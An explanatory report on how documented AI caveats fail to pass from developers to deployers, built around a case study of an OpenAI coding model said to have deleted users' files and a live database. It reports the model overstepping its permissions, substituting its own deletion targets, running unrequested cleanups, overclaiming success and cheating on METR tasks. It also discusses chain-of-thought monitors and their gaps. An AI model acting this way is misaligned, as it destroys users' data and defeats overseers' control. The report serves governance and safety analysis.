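# How Documented Caveats About AI Systems Get Lost Between Developers and Deployers

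## What a caveat is and whom it has to reach

In artificial intelligence (AI) documentation, a caveat is a written statement that limits how far people can rely on an AI system or on a test result about it. Companies that train AI models publish many caveats, including uses the model is unfit for, odd behaviour found in testing, and conditions under which a score holds. But few organisations that use AI train their own models, and many get the model inside a product that another company built. The people who know about a fault usually work for a different employer from the people who could guard against it, and caveats get lost between them.

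### The chain from developer to user

The developer trains a model and writes its first documentation. An integrator builds a product on another organisation's model. The deployer puts the product to use and chooses its settings and permissions. The end user works with it day to day. In a company with an IT department, an administrator acts for the deployer and the rest of the staff are end users. Someone who buys a subscription for themselves is both deployer and end user.

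The EU's AI Act uses its own terms for these parties, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or model and markets it under their own name. This includes both developers and integrators, and an integrator is also a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist is therefore not a deployer under the Act, but is one in this report.

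For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models with Sol as the flagship, on 9 July 2026. The same day, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, began adding the models to Copilot, its programming assistant (GitHub, 2026). In this chain, OpenAI is the developer, GitHub is the integrator, and a business that pays for Copilot is the deployer. The business's administrator decides which models staff can choose, and a programmer who picks Sol is the end user.

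Inside Copilot, Sol can work as an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that Sol had a greater tendency than the previous model to go beyond what the user intended, though the rate stayed low. It advises users to supervise Sol when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. GitHub's announcement recommended Sol for "demanding, long-running agentic work" but did not mention supervision. The next section returns to this omission and describes users who lost files.

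A handover is any point where information about a system passes from one person, team, document or organisation to another. This chain has handovers from OpenAI to GitHub, from GitHub to the administrator, and from the administrator to the programmer. Each company also has internal handovers, such as the one from OpenAI's testers to whoever wrote the card.

A party that misses a caveat can seldom work it out from what it can see. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, an application developer adds guardrails and company knowledge, and users personalise the result. Each typically sees and controls only the part it manages. In the Sol caveat, OpenAI observed that the overreach could be more pronounced when the system prompt (the standing instructions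 a model receives ahead of the user's own) stressed persistence. Integrators write the system prompts for their products, so an integrator who misses the caveat can make the fault worse without knowing it.

### The documents

A model card is a published document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Each card would be one or two pages long, with headings for out-of-scope uses and "Caveats and Recommendations". They intended the cards for readers including software developers, companies choosing a model, policymakers and people affected by a model's output.

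A system card covers a model together with its safeguards and other surrounding parts. Meta argued for this wider format in 2022, saying that a model may behave differently in different systems, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. In practice, "model card" and "system card" are sometimes used for the same document. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6, but GitHub's list of models labels its link "GPT-5.6 model card". The documents have also grown well past two pages. The GPT-5.6 card covers hacking, health advice, mental health and the model's hidden reasoning, and includes more than a dozen charts.

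Evaluation reports, written by the developer or an outside tester, give test results at greater length and are often part of a technical report. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, note that the technical reports for models such as GPT-4 can exceed 50 dense pages. Such reports suit researchers, but other readers may get little from them.

Vendor documentation is what an integrator writes about its own product. For example, GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents lists intended uses and limitations and has a section of advice for deployers and end users.

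In the AI Act, "instructions for use" means the information a provider gives a deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. According to the European Commission text, the provider's promotional and sales materials also help define the intended purpose, so a marketing line about what a model is best for can carry legal weight alongside the warnings.

A usage policy sets rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for the Claude models prohibits some uses for everyone, adds requirements for high-risk uses, and gives further guidelines for cases such as agents and products for minors.

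### Four kinds of caveat

The simplest caveat names a use to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues gave the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). GitHub tells customers to use Copilot's automatic code review as a supplement to human review, not a replacement. Readers can follow such advice without knowing how the model works, but they have to recognise that it applies to what they plan to do.

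Other caveats report behaviour observed in testing. OpenAI found that Sol sometimes treated an action as allowed unless the user had explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it. Integrators can add their own findings. GitHub warns on its model comparison page that the Chinese model Kimi K3 showed elevated risk on some prompts in pre-release testing and refused sensitive requests less consistently than some other models.

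A condition on a test result is easier to overlook, because people can copy the number without it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without system-level safeguards. It also ran its jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick the model out of refusing, without the full set of safeguards it uses in production. GitHub ran the evaluations in its application card with safety components already in place. Read without their condition, OpenAI's jailbreak scores probably make its own products look easier to abuse than they are, since those products have further safeguards. A score measured with safeguards on overstates the safety of a product for any customer who switches them off. Similarly, OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to stop them overwriting users' data, so an integrator who wrote a different prompt had no assurance of the same result.

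The reasoning setting used in testing also matters. For *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the highest setting and its safety evaluations at the lowest (the least thinking before an answer), because the lowest covers the vast majority of use. OpenAI suspects that Sol's overreach comes partly from its persistence at the highest settings, so the safety scores give little reassurance to a deployer who runs agents at those settings.

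Finally, a caveat can name a control that the developer counts on the user to supply, such as a check, a limit or a person. OpenAI's advice to supervise the agent is one example. Such controls are often tied to an observed behaviour, but even a single document can list the behaviour and the control in different places. OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know, including Sol's tendency to exceed the user's intent, but that list omits the advice to supervise, which comes much later, in the chapter on alignment.

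### Five ways a caveat fails

Developers differ greatly in how much they document. NTIA found that Google's card for PaLM 2 discussed intended uses and known limitations, but that Google had released no such document for Bard, the chatbot it built on that model. Meta described the training data of its first LLaMA model in detail and that of LLaMA 2 hardly at all. NTIA noted that such uneven documentation makes it hard for readers to tell obfuscation from things the developer did not know. This report is about caveats that somebody wrote down. It considers an unwritten caveat only where the developer knew of a finding and left it out, since a fault that no test has found is a problem for testers.

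On its comparison page, GitHub recommends GPT-5.6 Sol for long-running agentic work but leaves the model's caveats behind a "further reading" link, whereas Kimi K3's caveats get a paragraph on the page itself. For the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the page has only "Coming soon" in place of the link. GitHub does ask for human oversight of Copilot's agents in general in its application card, but it does not pass on the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had a greater tendency to overstep than the previous model.

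A caveat can go unread because a small change in a product's settings removes the occasion to read it. When GPT-5.6 came out, a company's administrator had to switch it on in GitHub Copilot, which gave them a chance to look up its caveats. Three weeks later, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced that new models would be on by default. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) records that enforcement began in late August. Administrators can opt out, and GitHub does not override their explicit choices. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* lists the models that stay off regardless: models not yet in general release, open-weight models (which anyone can download), models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, and models that break a customer's own rules on data location or government security approval.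 None of these exceptions depends directly on what a developer saw in testing. GitHub does recommend that administrators keep up with new releases, and it is considering whether to make them choose the default policy explicitly.

A user can read a caveat and still not act on it. GitHub warns that some commands suggested by Copilot's command-line tool could delete files or format a hard drive, and the tool asks permission before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous. But a user can waive every prompt with a single option, and GitHub notes that people will typically grant full permissions in autopilot mode, where the tool works through a task without stopping for approval. They may do this even if they know about the warning. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for AI documentation and 22 publications with evidence about their use. The obstacles they identified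 included weak incentives, a shortage of resources, and documents that fit badly into people's daily work. Only eight of the 37 frameworks came with any evidence on how they were implemented.

A team can act on a caveat and later forget it. Suppose a team requires a person to approve every deletion by its coding agent. A year later, the person who wrote the rule has left and the model has been replaced twice. A new colleague removes the approval step because it is slow and nobody remembers what it was for.

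### Binding caveats

Most of the caveats above are advice. Sol, for example, still runs if nobody supervises it. A binding caveat is backed by something, such as a technical limit, a contract term or a legal duty, that stops or changes deployment when people do not meet the caveat.

GitHub's cloud agent, the version of Copilot that works on GitHub's own servers, can push code only to a single side branch, never directly to a project's default branch. That limit holds whether or not anyone has read the documentation. The permission prompts in the command-line tool are a weaker safeguard because the user can waive them. Anthropic sets requirements through its terms of use. Its *Usage Policy Update* says that legal, financial and employment-related uses of Claude need safeguards such as a human in the loop and disclosure that AI is involved, but only where consumers see the output, not in dealings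 between businesses. The law can also impose requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions covering their limitations and human oversight.

### The tasks that keep a caveat in force

A caveat can survive several handovers and still fail at the next one, so it helps to take the work in order.

1. Writing the caveat so that the next organisation can act on it. Safety engineers have a form for this, the application condition: the maker of a component states a condition, and the user of the component must show that they meet it.
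2. Passing it on. People retell warnings in their own words, programmers copy and adapt models, and vendors stand between the developer and the organisation that uses the product.
3. Receiving it. A deployer can keep a caveat register, which is a list of the caveats that apply to a system, each with an owner, a control and a review date.
4. Building it into the product, so that it still has an effect when the user has read nothing.
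5. Making it binding by licence, contract or law. One tool is the flow-down term, a clause that every recipient must pass on to the next.
6. Keeping it known as staff leave and new model versions arrive.

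## One caveat followed from a system card to deleted files

OpenAI published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to overstep on 26 June 2026, thirteen days before the model's general release. Soon after the release, users reported that Sol had deleted their home directories (the folders that hold their personal files) and, in one case, the contents of a live database. The deletions that OpenAI later explained happened in Codex, its own coding agent, so there was no outside integrator between OpenAI and the users who needed the warning.

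### The warning and its place in the card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied a preview limited to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The card opens with a list of the five most important things to know. The first item begins with two sentences on the models' cybersecurity skills. In a third sentence, OpenAI adds, citing "separate evaluations", that GPT-5.6 oversteps more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". The list does not mention deleted data. OpenAI kept the sentence about overstepping in the same place in the second card, issued with the general release on 9 July.

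In section 7.2 of the PDF (pages 18 to 20), OpenAI attributed the overreach to eagerness to finish the task combined with too permissive a reading of instructions. It listed carelessness with actions "which may be destructive beyond the scope of the task" among the consequences. Most cases were mild, such as overclaiming success, but OpenAI wrote that they could occasionally extend to deleting important data.

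OpenAI graded the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", and OpenAI's first example is deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user. Severity 4 is reserved for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not seen from Sol.

An incident inside the company resembled what users later reported. An employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It stopped when the employee objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

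The advice to supervise the agent is near the top of section 7.2, in a two-sentence paragraph. The other sentence reports that the model had significantly accelerated OpenAI's development work.

Section 3.3, on page 10, covers accidental destruction of data. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used training to replace the extra prompting that had helped protect users' data in earlier models, partly to allow greater autonomy. To test the model, OpenAI plants changes and data in its workspace and checks whether it can finish its task without overwriting them. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, and the same on a measure that also required completing the task. If GPT-5.5 had the extra prompting during the test, as OpenAI's description suggests, Sol's result is respectable. But overwriting data inside a workspace is quite different from deleting a home directory, and section 3.3 doesn't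 refer readers to the overreach described in section 7.2.

### What the measured rate counts

OpenAI gave the rates of severity-3 behaviour only in a chart. Before the general release, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the longest bar at 0.251%, or 1 in 400 tasks. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the chart the same way and noted that this bar was for circumventing restrictions. The bar for destructive actions is much shorter. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) puts it at 0.019% for Sol, roughly six times the 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The figure that drew the most attention therefore didn't measure the behaviour that deleted users' files.

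The rate is per turn, not per task. OpenAI took the opening stretches of real coding sessions by its own staff, had both models continue from the same point, and classified only the final turn. A long task can contain many turns, so the chance of trouble somewhere in a task may be higher than the rate in the chart. A single turn can also include many actions, so the rate can't be multiplied by a count of actions. Vaughan overstated the risk by applying the 0.019% rate to the thousands of actions a heavy user's agent might take in a day, and concluded that a destructive event was a statistical inevitability within a working week. A deployer has to establish the unit before converting the rate into an expected number of incidents. A later section works through that conversion.

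OpenAI detected the behaviour with an automated monitor that judged each turn by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before and between actions. Zvi objected that this counts behaviour as misaligned only if the reasoning looks incriminating. A typing slip that the model never noticed might leave no trace there, so the rate probably misses some honest mistakes. The sixfold rise may also overstate the change, because OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which makes them easier for a monitor to catch.

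OpenAI noted further limits to the results. It could not let the models rerun real commands, so another model simulated the output. When asked to pick the genuine session out of a pair, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's staff also often use the highest reasoning settings, which seem to make the overreach worse. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size, which is some reassurance about the method. OpenAI still cautioned that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

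### From the preview to the deletions

Specialists read the caveat well before the release. Zvi reported that Micah Carroll of OpenAI had called the findings on agentic coding concerning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had seen related behaviour when it gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer reported that Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure robust.

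Both commentators doubted the advice to supervise. Zvi wrote, "Users are increasingly not supervising the work. That's the whole idea." Transformer added that inexperienced users probably would not catch an overstep until the damage was done.

The general release followed on 9 July. By 12 July the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, had listed the deletions in its incident monitor. The entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), noted that OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand.

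Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, collected three accounts. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running "rm -rf", which deletes files without moving them to the Trash, and he acknowledged using full-access mode. Joey Kudish, a developer, said Sol completed his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts), which began deleting his home directory. He recovered the files from backups. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, lost the contents of a live production database. In his screenshot, the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" that cleared the tables.

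On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published an explanation, which the programmer Willison (2026) reposted. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without its sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files, or auto-review, in which a second agent vets risky actions. Sol would try to change $HOME to set up a temporary directory, then make "an honest mistake" and delete $HOME instead.

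On Mac and Linux systems, the HOME variable stores the location of the user's home directory. A programmer may set HOME to a scratch folder during a test, then delete that folder with a command that refers to HOME. If the change has not taken effect where the delete command runs, the command erases the real home directory.

Others repeated Sottiaux's "most commonly" in stronger terms. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed it to "almost always", and Vaughan wrote that every reported incident involved full access with no sandbox. Of the three users in Ticong's article, only Shumer is described as having used that mode.

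### What a Codex user saw

Codex users did get a warning about full access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page from June 2026, Codex ran inside the sandbox by default. In the app, a selector under the message box offered "Default permissions", "Full access" and a custom configuration. Full access removed the limits on file and network access and stopped Codex from asking for approval.

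OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from the same month, marked the combination of no sandbox and no approvals "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended". The command-line option for it is "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", which has a shorter alias, "yolo". According to an OpenAI help page, the "Elevated Risk" label marks features whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties.

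These warnings were blunt but gave users little idea of what might go wrong. The specific dangers on the security page were mostly attacks, such as hidden instructions in a web page or a malicious project that steals credentials. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from about 2 July, reserved full access for cases where "that broad access is intentional", a condition that excludes hardly anyone, since anyone who switches on full access intends to. None of the pages tied the risk to a particular model.

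The wording had barely changed in a year. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), from August of that year, described full access and added "Exercise caution before doing so". The June 2026 page has "Use caution before doing so". OpenAI had released several models in between, and because the warning stayed the same for all of them, users could not learn from it that the newest one was more likely to destroy data. Codex also stores a user's preferred permissions in a settings file, so someone who had chosen full access under GPT-5.5 could move to Sol without choosing again.

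People had practical reasons to choose full-access mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explained in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that until April, Codex users had to choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and a full-access mode that removed both the interruptions and the oversight. OpenAI offered auto-review as an alternative to both, but users had to turn it on.

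### The handover where the caveat stopped

There were two caveats, and they failed at different points. The general one, that full access is risky, appeared in the Codex documentation and the names of the settings, but some users chose full access anyway. The specific one, that Sol oversteps more than GPT-5.5 and needs supervision on long tasks, stayed in the system card. It didn't get from the people at OpenAI who tested the model to those who wrote the documentation and controls for Codex.

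OpenAI's response supports this. In mid-July, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI was updating its developer documentation and steering users toward safer permission modes. OpenAI could have taken both steps on 9 July, or on 26 June, when it had already published the finding. It is unclear whether the revised guidance mentions the difference between models.

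OpenAI linked to the card in its announcement of the preview, but presented it as a place to find additional safety evaluations and did not indicate that it also contained operating advice for programmers. A Codex user would have had to follow the link and read to page 18 to find that advice. The caveat was lost even though OpenAI was both developer and integrator, and it was also lost between OpenAI and GitHub.

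OpenAI's employees were better protected than its customers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* describes how the company keeps the agent within clear technical boundaries, makes higher-risk actions explicit, and records what the agent does. For customers, Codex does not export such records by default.

### Whether the card predicted these deletions

The $HOME fault is poor evidence that OpenAI predicted the deletions and users ignored the warning. Section 7.2 is mainly about a model that interprets the user's permission too broadly. Deleting the wrong directory because of a mix-up over a variable is an ordinary scripting error, and a model that interprets its permissions strictly could make it too.

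Other agents had made similar errors. In December 2025, Willison (2025) posted a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac because a delete command mistakenly ended with the symbol for the home directory. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* described how a misplaced backslash caused a cleanup of temporary folders to erase everything on the drive. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a forum post from March, a user of GPT-5.4 in full-access mode reported losing files from the desktop and several other folders outside the project. The standing warning about full access covered this kind of accident better than section 7.2 did.

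The other reports more closely match the behavior described in the card. Kudish's agent started a cleanup that nobody had asked for, which is the overreach OpenAI described, and then got the path wrong. The $HOME explanation does not cover Lemos's database. Sol ran destructive tests against live data, which looks much like the carelessness in section 7.2. Without the full session, though, nobody can say whether Sol misjudged what it was allowed to do or which database it was connected to. Sottiaux claimed only to describe the most common pattern, so his account and the card can both be right about different incidents.

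The tendency described in the card may have contributed even to the $HOME deletions. A model that creates and deletes temporary directories without being asked has more chances to delete the wrong directory. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether Sol made this mistake more often than earlier models or was just the model many people were running with full access in July.

Reading the card might not have changed what a user did. The advice was to "supervise the agent's work", and section 7.2 does not mention the sandbox, full access or backups. In full-access mode Codex does not pause before it runs a command, so a person who watched every line might have seen the deletion only as it happened. In OpenAI's own example, the employee whose virtual machines Sol deleted was paying enough attention to object and still may have lost work.

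A reader could have drawn the more useful conclusion that a model that substitutes its own targets when asked to delete something should not have access to the whole disk, but readers had to infer this themselves. An administrator could do more about it than an individual because, as Vaughan notes, a company can enforce a minimum level of sandboxing on all its programmers' machines.

OpenAI's other messages were also in tension with the advice. Trębacz and colleagues had written in April that auto-review increased the company's confidence in running long tasks without a person watching in real time. Auto-review is a form of supervision, but an imperfect one. Vaughan describes an April case in which the reviewing agent approved the deletion of a project after the coding agent wrongly concluded that its rewrite was finished. He also records that on 13 July, while users were reporting deletions,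 OpenAI had to reverse a change that had altered the reviewer's instructions. Users could not tell from the card whether auto-review counted as supervision.

### What OpenAI changed

The first change to Codex came on 16 July, the day of Sottiaux's explanation. According to Vaughan, version 0.144.5 recognised more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons when it rejected a command. He notes that a list of known dangerous patterns cannot cover every way of writing a destructive command. He also writes that Codex already blocked the plain "rm -rf" command under every approval setting, which seems to conflict with Shumer's screenshot of that command. The check may not have worked in full-access mode the way he describes.

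it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reported that OpenAI also planned to update the system instructions and give users stronger guidance on permission settings. The Decoder wrote that a post-mortem would follow within days and that OpenAI did not think such deletions should happen even in unprotected mode.

In August, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reported that OpenAI had instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added safety training against destructive behaviour. All three measures work without the user having read anything. The new instruction partly reverses OpenAI's decision a month earlier to release GPT-5.6 without extra cautious prompting (section 3.3), but it addresses only the $HOME mistake and would not have helped Lemos.

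The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, appears to overstep less. In the system card summary, OpenAI reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. It also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI gave the improvement its own numbered point in the summary, whereas the deterioration in GPT-5.6 had shared one with hacking.

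Half of Sol's rate may still be high. If destructive actions also fell by half, Astra would still commit them about three times as often as GPT-5.5 did in the earlier simulation, although OpenAI may have changed its method since. Destructive actions are also such a small share of the flags that a simulation of this size might contain only about ten for Sol, too few to measure a halving with any confidence.

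Complaints about Codex have continued with other models in the GPT-6 family. In an autumn GitHub report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blamed GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage after a request to restart a machine.

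## Writing a caveat that the next organisation can act on

OpenAI's advice to supervise GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed little of what its testers knew. A developer has to turn its testers' findings into a statement that someone at another company, who never saw the tests, can use.

### The parts of a usable caveat

A usable caveat has seven parts: the behaviour, the conditions under which it appeared, how often it happened, the configuration tested, the harm it could do, the control the user must supply, and the event that makes the caveat out of date.

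A caveat has to describe the behaviour specifically enough for readers to recognise it when they see it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects thousands of risk statements from model cards. Some developers wrote that their model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which is true of every model. Others named a dialect, a type of image damage or a single emotion label that their model handled badly, and a buyer can test for those.

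The test conditions let readers compare the test with their own plans. A developer that saw a problem only under certain conditions should say whether it tested any others. OpenAI, for example, measured Sol's overreach only among its own staff.

A caveat can express frequency as a number or as a word such as "rare". In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns with Sol would break its harassment policy, but in the text it described the rates of overreach only as "low" and left the figures to a chart. Different writers can describe the same result in very different words. When Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on the test of overwriting users' data, OpenAI wrote that Sol "remains strong", while Zvi called the result "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

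A number in a caveat also needs a unit, a margin of error and a description of the type of test that produced it. When OpenAI compared its ChatGPT simulations of misaligned behaviour with what GPT-5.5 actually did, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so an estimate of 10 in 100,000 could easily mean a real rate of 7 or 15. OpenAI also warns that error rates from its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use.

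The configuration covers the model version, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting and the safeguards. If the developer doesn't know or won't disclose one of these, marking the item as missing is more helpful than leaving it out, because the reader then knows what to ask for. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results, includes a sentence for this case: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

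A caveat should describe the harm concretely enough for the next organisation to prevent it. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues judged this too vague to help with mitigation, since it could refer to a deepfake scam, political disinformation or something else.

A control should be something a person can do and then check. Someone told to "supervise" has no obvious way to tell when they have done enough. OpenAI describes a more usable control elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card. It trained the model to follow a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when to ask the user before a risky action, and companies that build on the model can write their own. That section is about agents that operate a computer for the user, and OpenAI does not mention the policy in its advice on coding agents.

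Finally, a caveat should name the event that would make it out of date. On 3 August, OpenAI added new results on prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) to the card. It left the June text of section 7.2, on overreach, unchanged, although it had investigated the deletions in July. A line such as "review after any confirmed loss of data" might have prompted an edit.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

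Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, with or without a model card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 (43%) had cards. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who downloaded a model could usually read a card for it.

A program then searched each card for keywords that mark the usual sections. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards but the limitations section in only 17.4%, and the rate for limitations was falling over time. Limitations sections were more common for popular models, appearing in 39% of the top 100 cards.

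Completed limitations sections did not always give readers much to act on. Some developers gave exact technical limits, such as a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. But among the top 100 cards, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, often one like "not intended for production". Such a broad disclaimer may protect the developer, but readers can't learn from it where the system fails. Part of the problem may be that limitations are hard to write about. In Hugging Face's own user research, limitations and intended uses were the most challenging sections to write.

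Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of a control group of 92 similar models. For the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups, possibly because the test overlapped with Thanksgiving. For the second batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the control group. This is weak evidence that cards attract users. Because the experiment measured only downloads, it doesn't show whether users read the limitations or heeded them.

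Each card ran to about 600 words and took only about 40 minutes to write, not counting any testing.

By July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, and Rao and colleagues found that documentation of risk had got worse. Only 14% of cards had a section on risks, limitations or misuse, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because developers had left in the template's placeholder text. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, named any risk, compared with at least 13% in the 2022 data. Exact duplicates made up 96% of the risk sections. Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers who adapt an existing model reuse its risk section.

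### Which harms developers leave out

Rao and colleagues built a catalog of 2,863 distinct risks from the sections that were not duplicates. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks, and reviewed the results by hand. They then compared what developers write about with the MIT Risk Repository, which holds 967 risks from published frameworks, mostly by researchers, and the AI Incident Database, which by January 2025 held 869 incidents drawn from media reports. This comparison used all 37,401 risk mentions on the cards, including duplicates.

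Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' mentions, and technical failures and limitations another 37%. These two categories also account for about half of the recorded incidents, so developers are writing about real problems. They mention the other five categories much less often.

| Type of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
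| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents.

These figures should be read with some care. They are shares, so heavy attention to bias lowers every other category's share. A card that a thousand developers copied counts a thousand times. Journalists also cover a deepfake scam more readily than a gradual loss of skill among office workers.

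The gap in malicious use may also matter less for handovers than its size suggests, because a caveat will not deter a fraudster (though it might lead a company that hosts an image generator to add checks). Overreliance accounts for a much smaller share of incidents and developers hardly ever mention it, but an ordinary deployer can do a lot about it, for example by requiring a second check on the model's output.

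### Frontier system cards

The companies with the most capable models publish far longer documents, but outside researchers have found gaps in those too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall probably came from a harder test, in which only nine indicators were unchanged, and from a different mix of companies. But some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

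Most of the companies publish evaluations of risk, but they tend to leave out the detail about method that anyone else would need to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can inflate a score. So of the seven parts of a caveat, the configuration is often the weak one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

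Documentation is thinner still for agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight per agent). Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine had published results on capability benchmarks, but only five had published results from the developer's own safety tests.

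Staufer and colleagues deliberately left out documents about the underlying models, so a blank entry doesn't mean that an agent's model has no caveats. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

None of these studies examined whether deployers read the cards. The nearest evidence comes from trials of shorter formats. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system with a full report. Members of the public gave the card 63 out of 100 for usability and the report 49. Developers and compliance experts also preferred the card, though less strongly, and some participants found it too simple for complex decisions. *Evaluation Cards* offers two views of the same records, with a plain summary by default and the methods for those who want them. Interviewees liked it, and one called the time it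 saved "huge". But these people had agreed to read the material, and an administrator switching on a new model may never open it.

### The advice to supervise, rewritten

The table below rewrites OpenAI's advice on Sol with all seven parts. The destructive-action rates are Vaughan's readings of OpenAI's chart.

| Part | Rewritten caveat | What the GPT-5.6 card supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Sol may do things you did not ask for, including deleting data outside the task. It tends to treat an action as allowed unless you have clearly forbidden it. | All of it |
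| Conditions | We saw this in our own staff's coding sessions. Take particular care on long tasks, at the highest reasoning settings and with prompts that stress persistence. | All of it, spread over three pages |
| Frequency | Seriously destructive actions: about 19 in 100,000 turns, against 3 for GPT-5.5. Rate per task: unknown. | Rates in a chart only; no rate per task |
| Configuration | Simulated tools, starting from real internal sessions. Sandbox and approval settings: to be added. | The simulation method, but **not the permission settings** |
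| Harm | You could lose important files, cloud data or unsaved work. | All of it, as scattered examples |
| Control | Block deletions outside the project folder unless a person approves each one. Keep live databases out of the agent's reach, and keep backups it cannot alter. | Only the advice to supervise; **the specific controls are missing** |
| Out of date when | The model, its system prompt or its default permissions change, or a user confirms a loss of data. | **Missing** |

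OpenAI had already published most of the first half and only needed to gather it in one place. The gaps are mainly in the parts a deployer would turn into settings.

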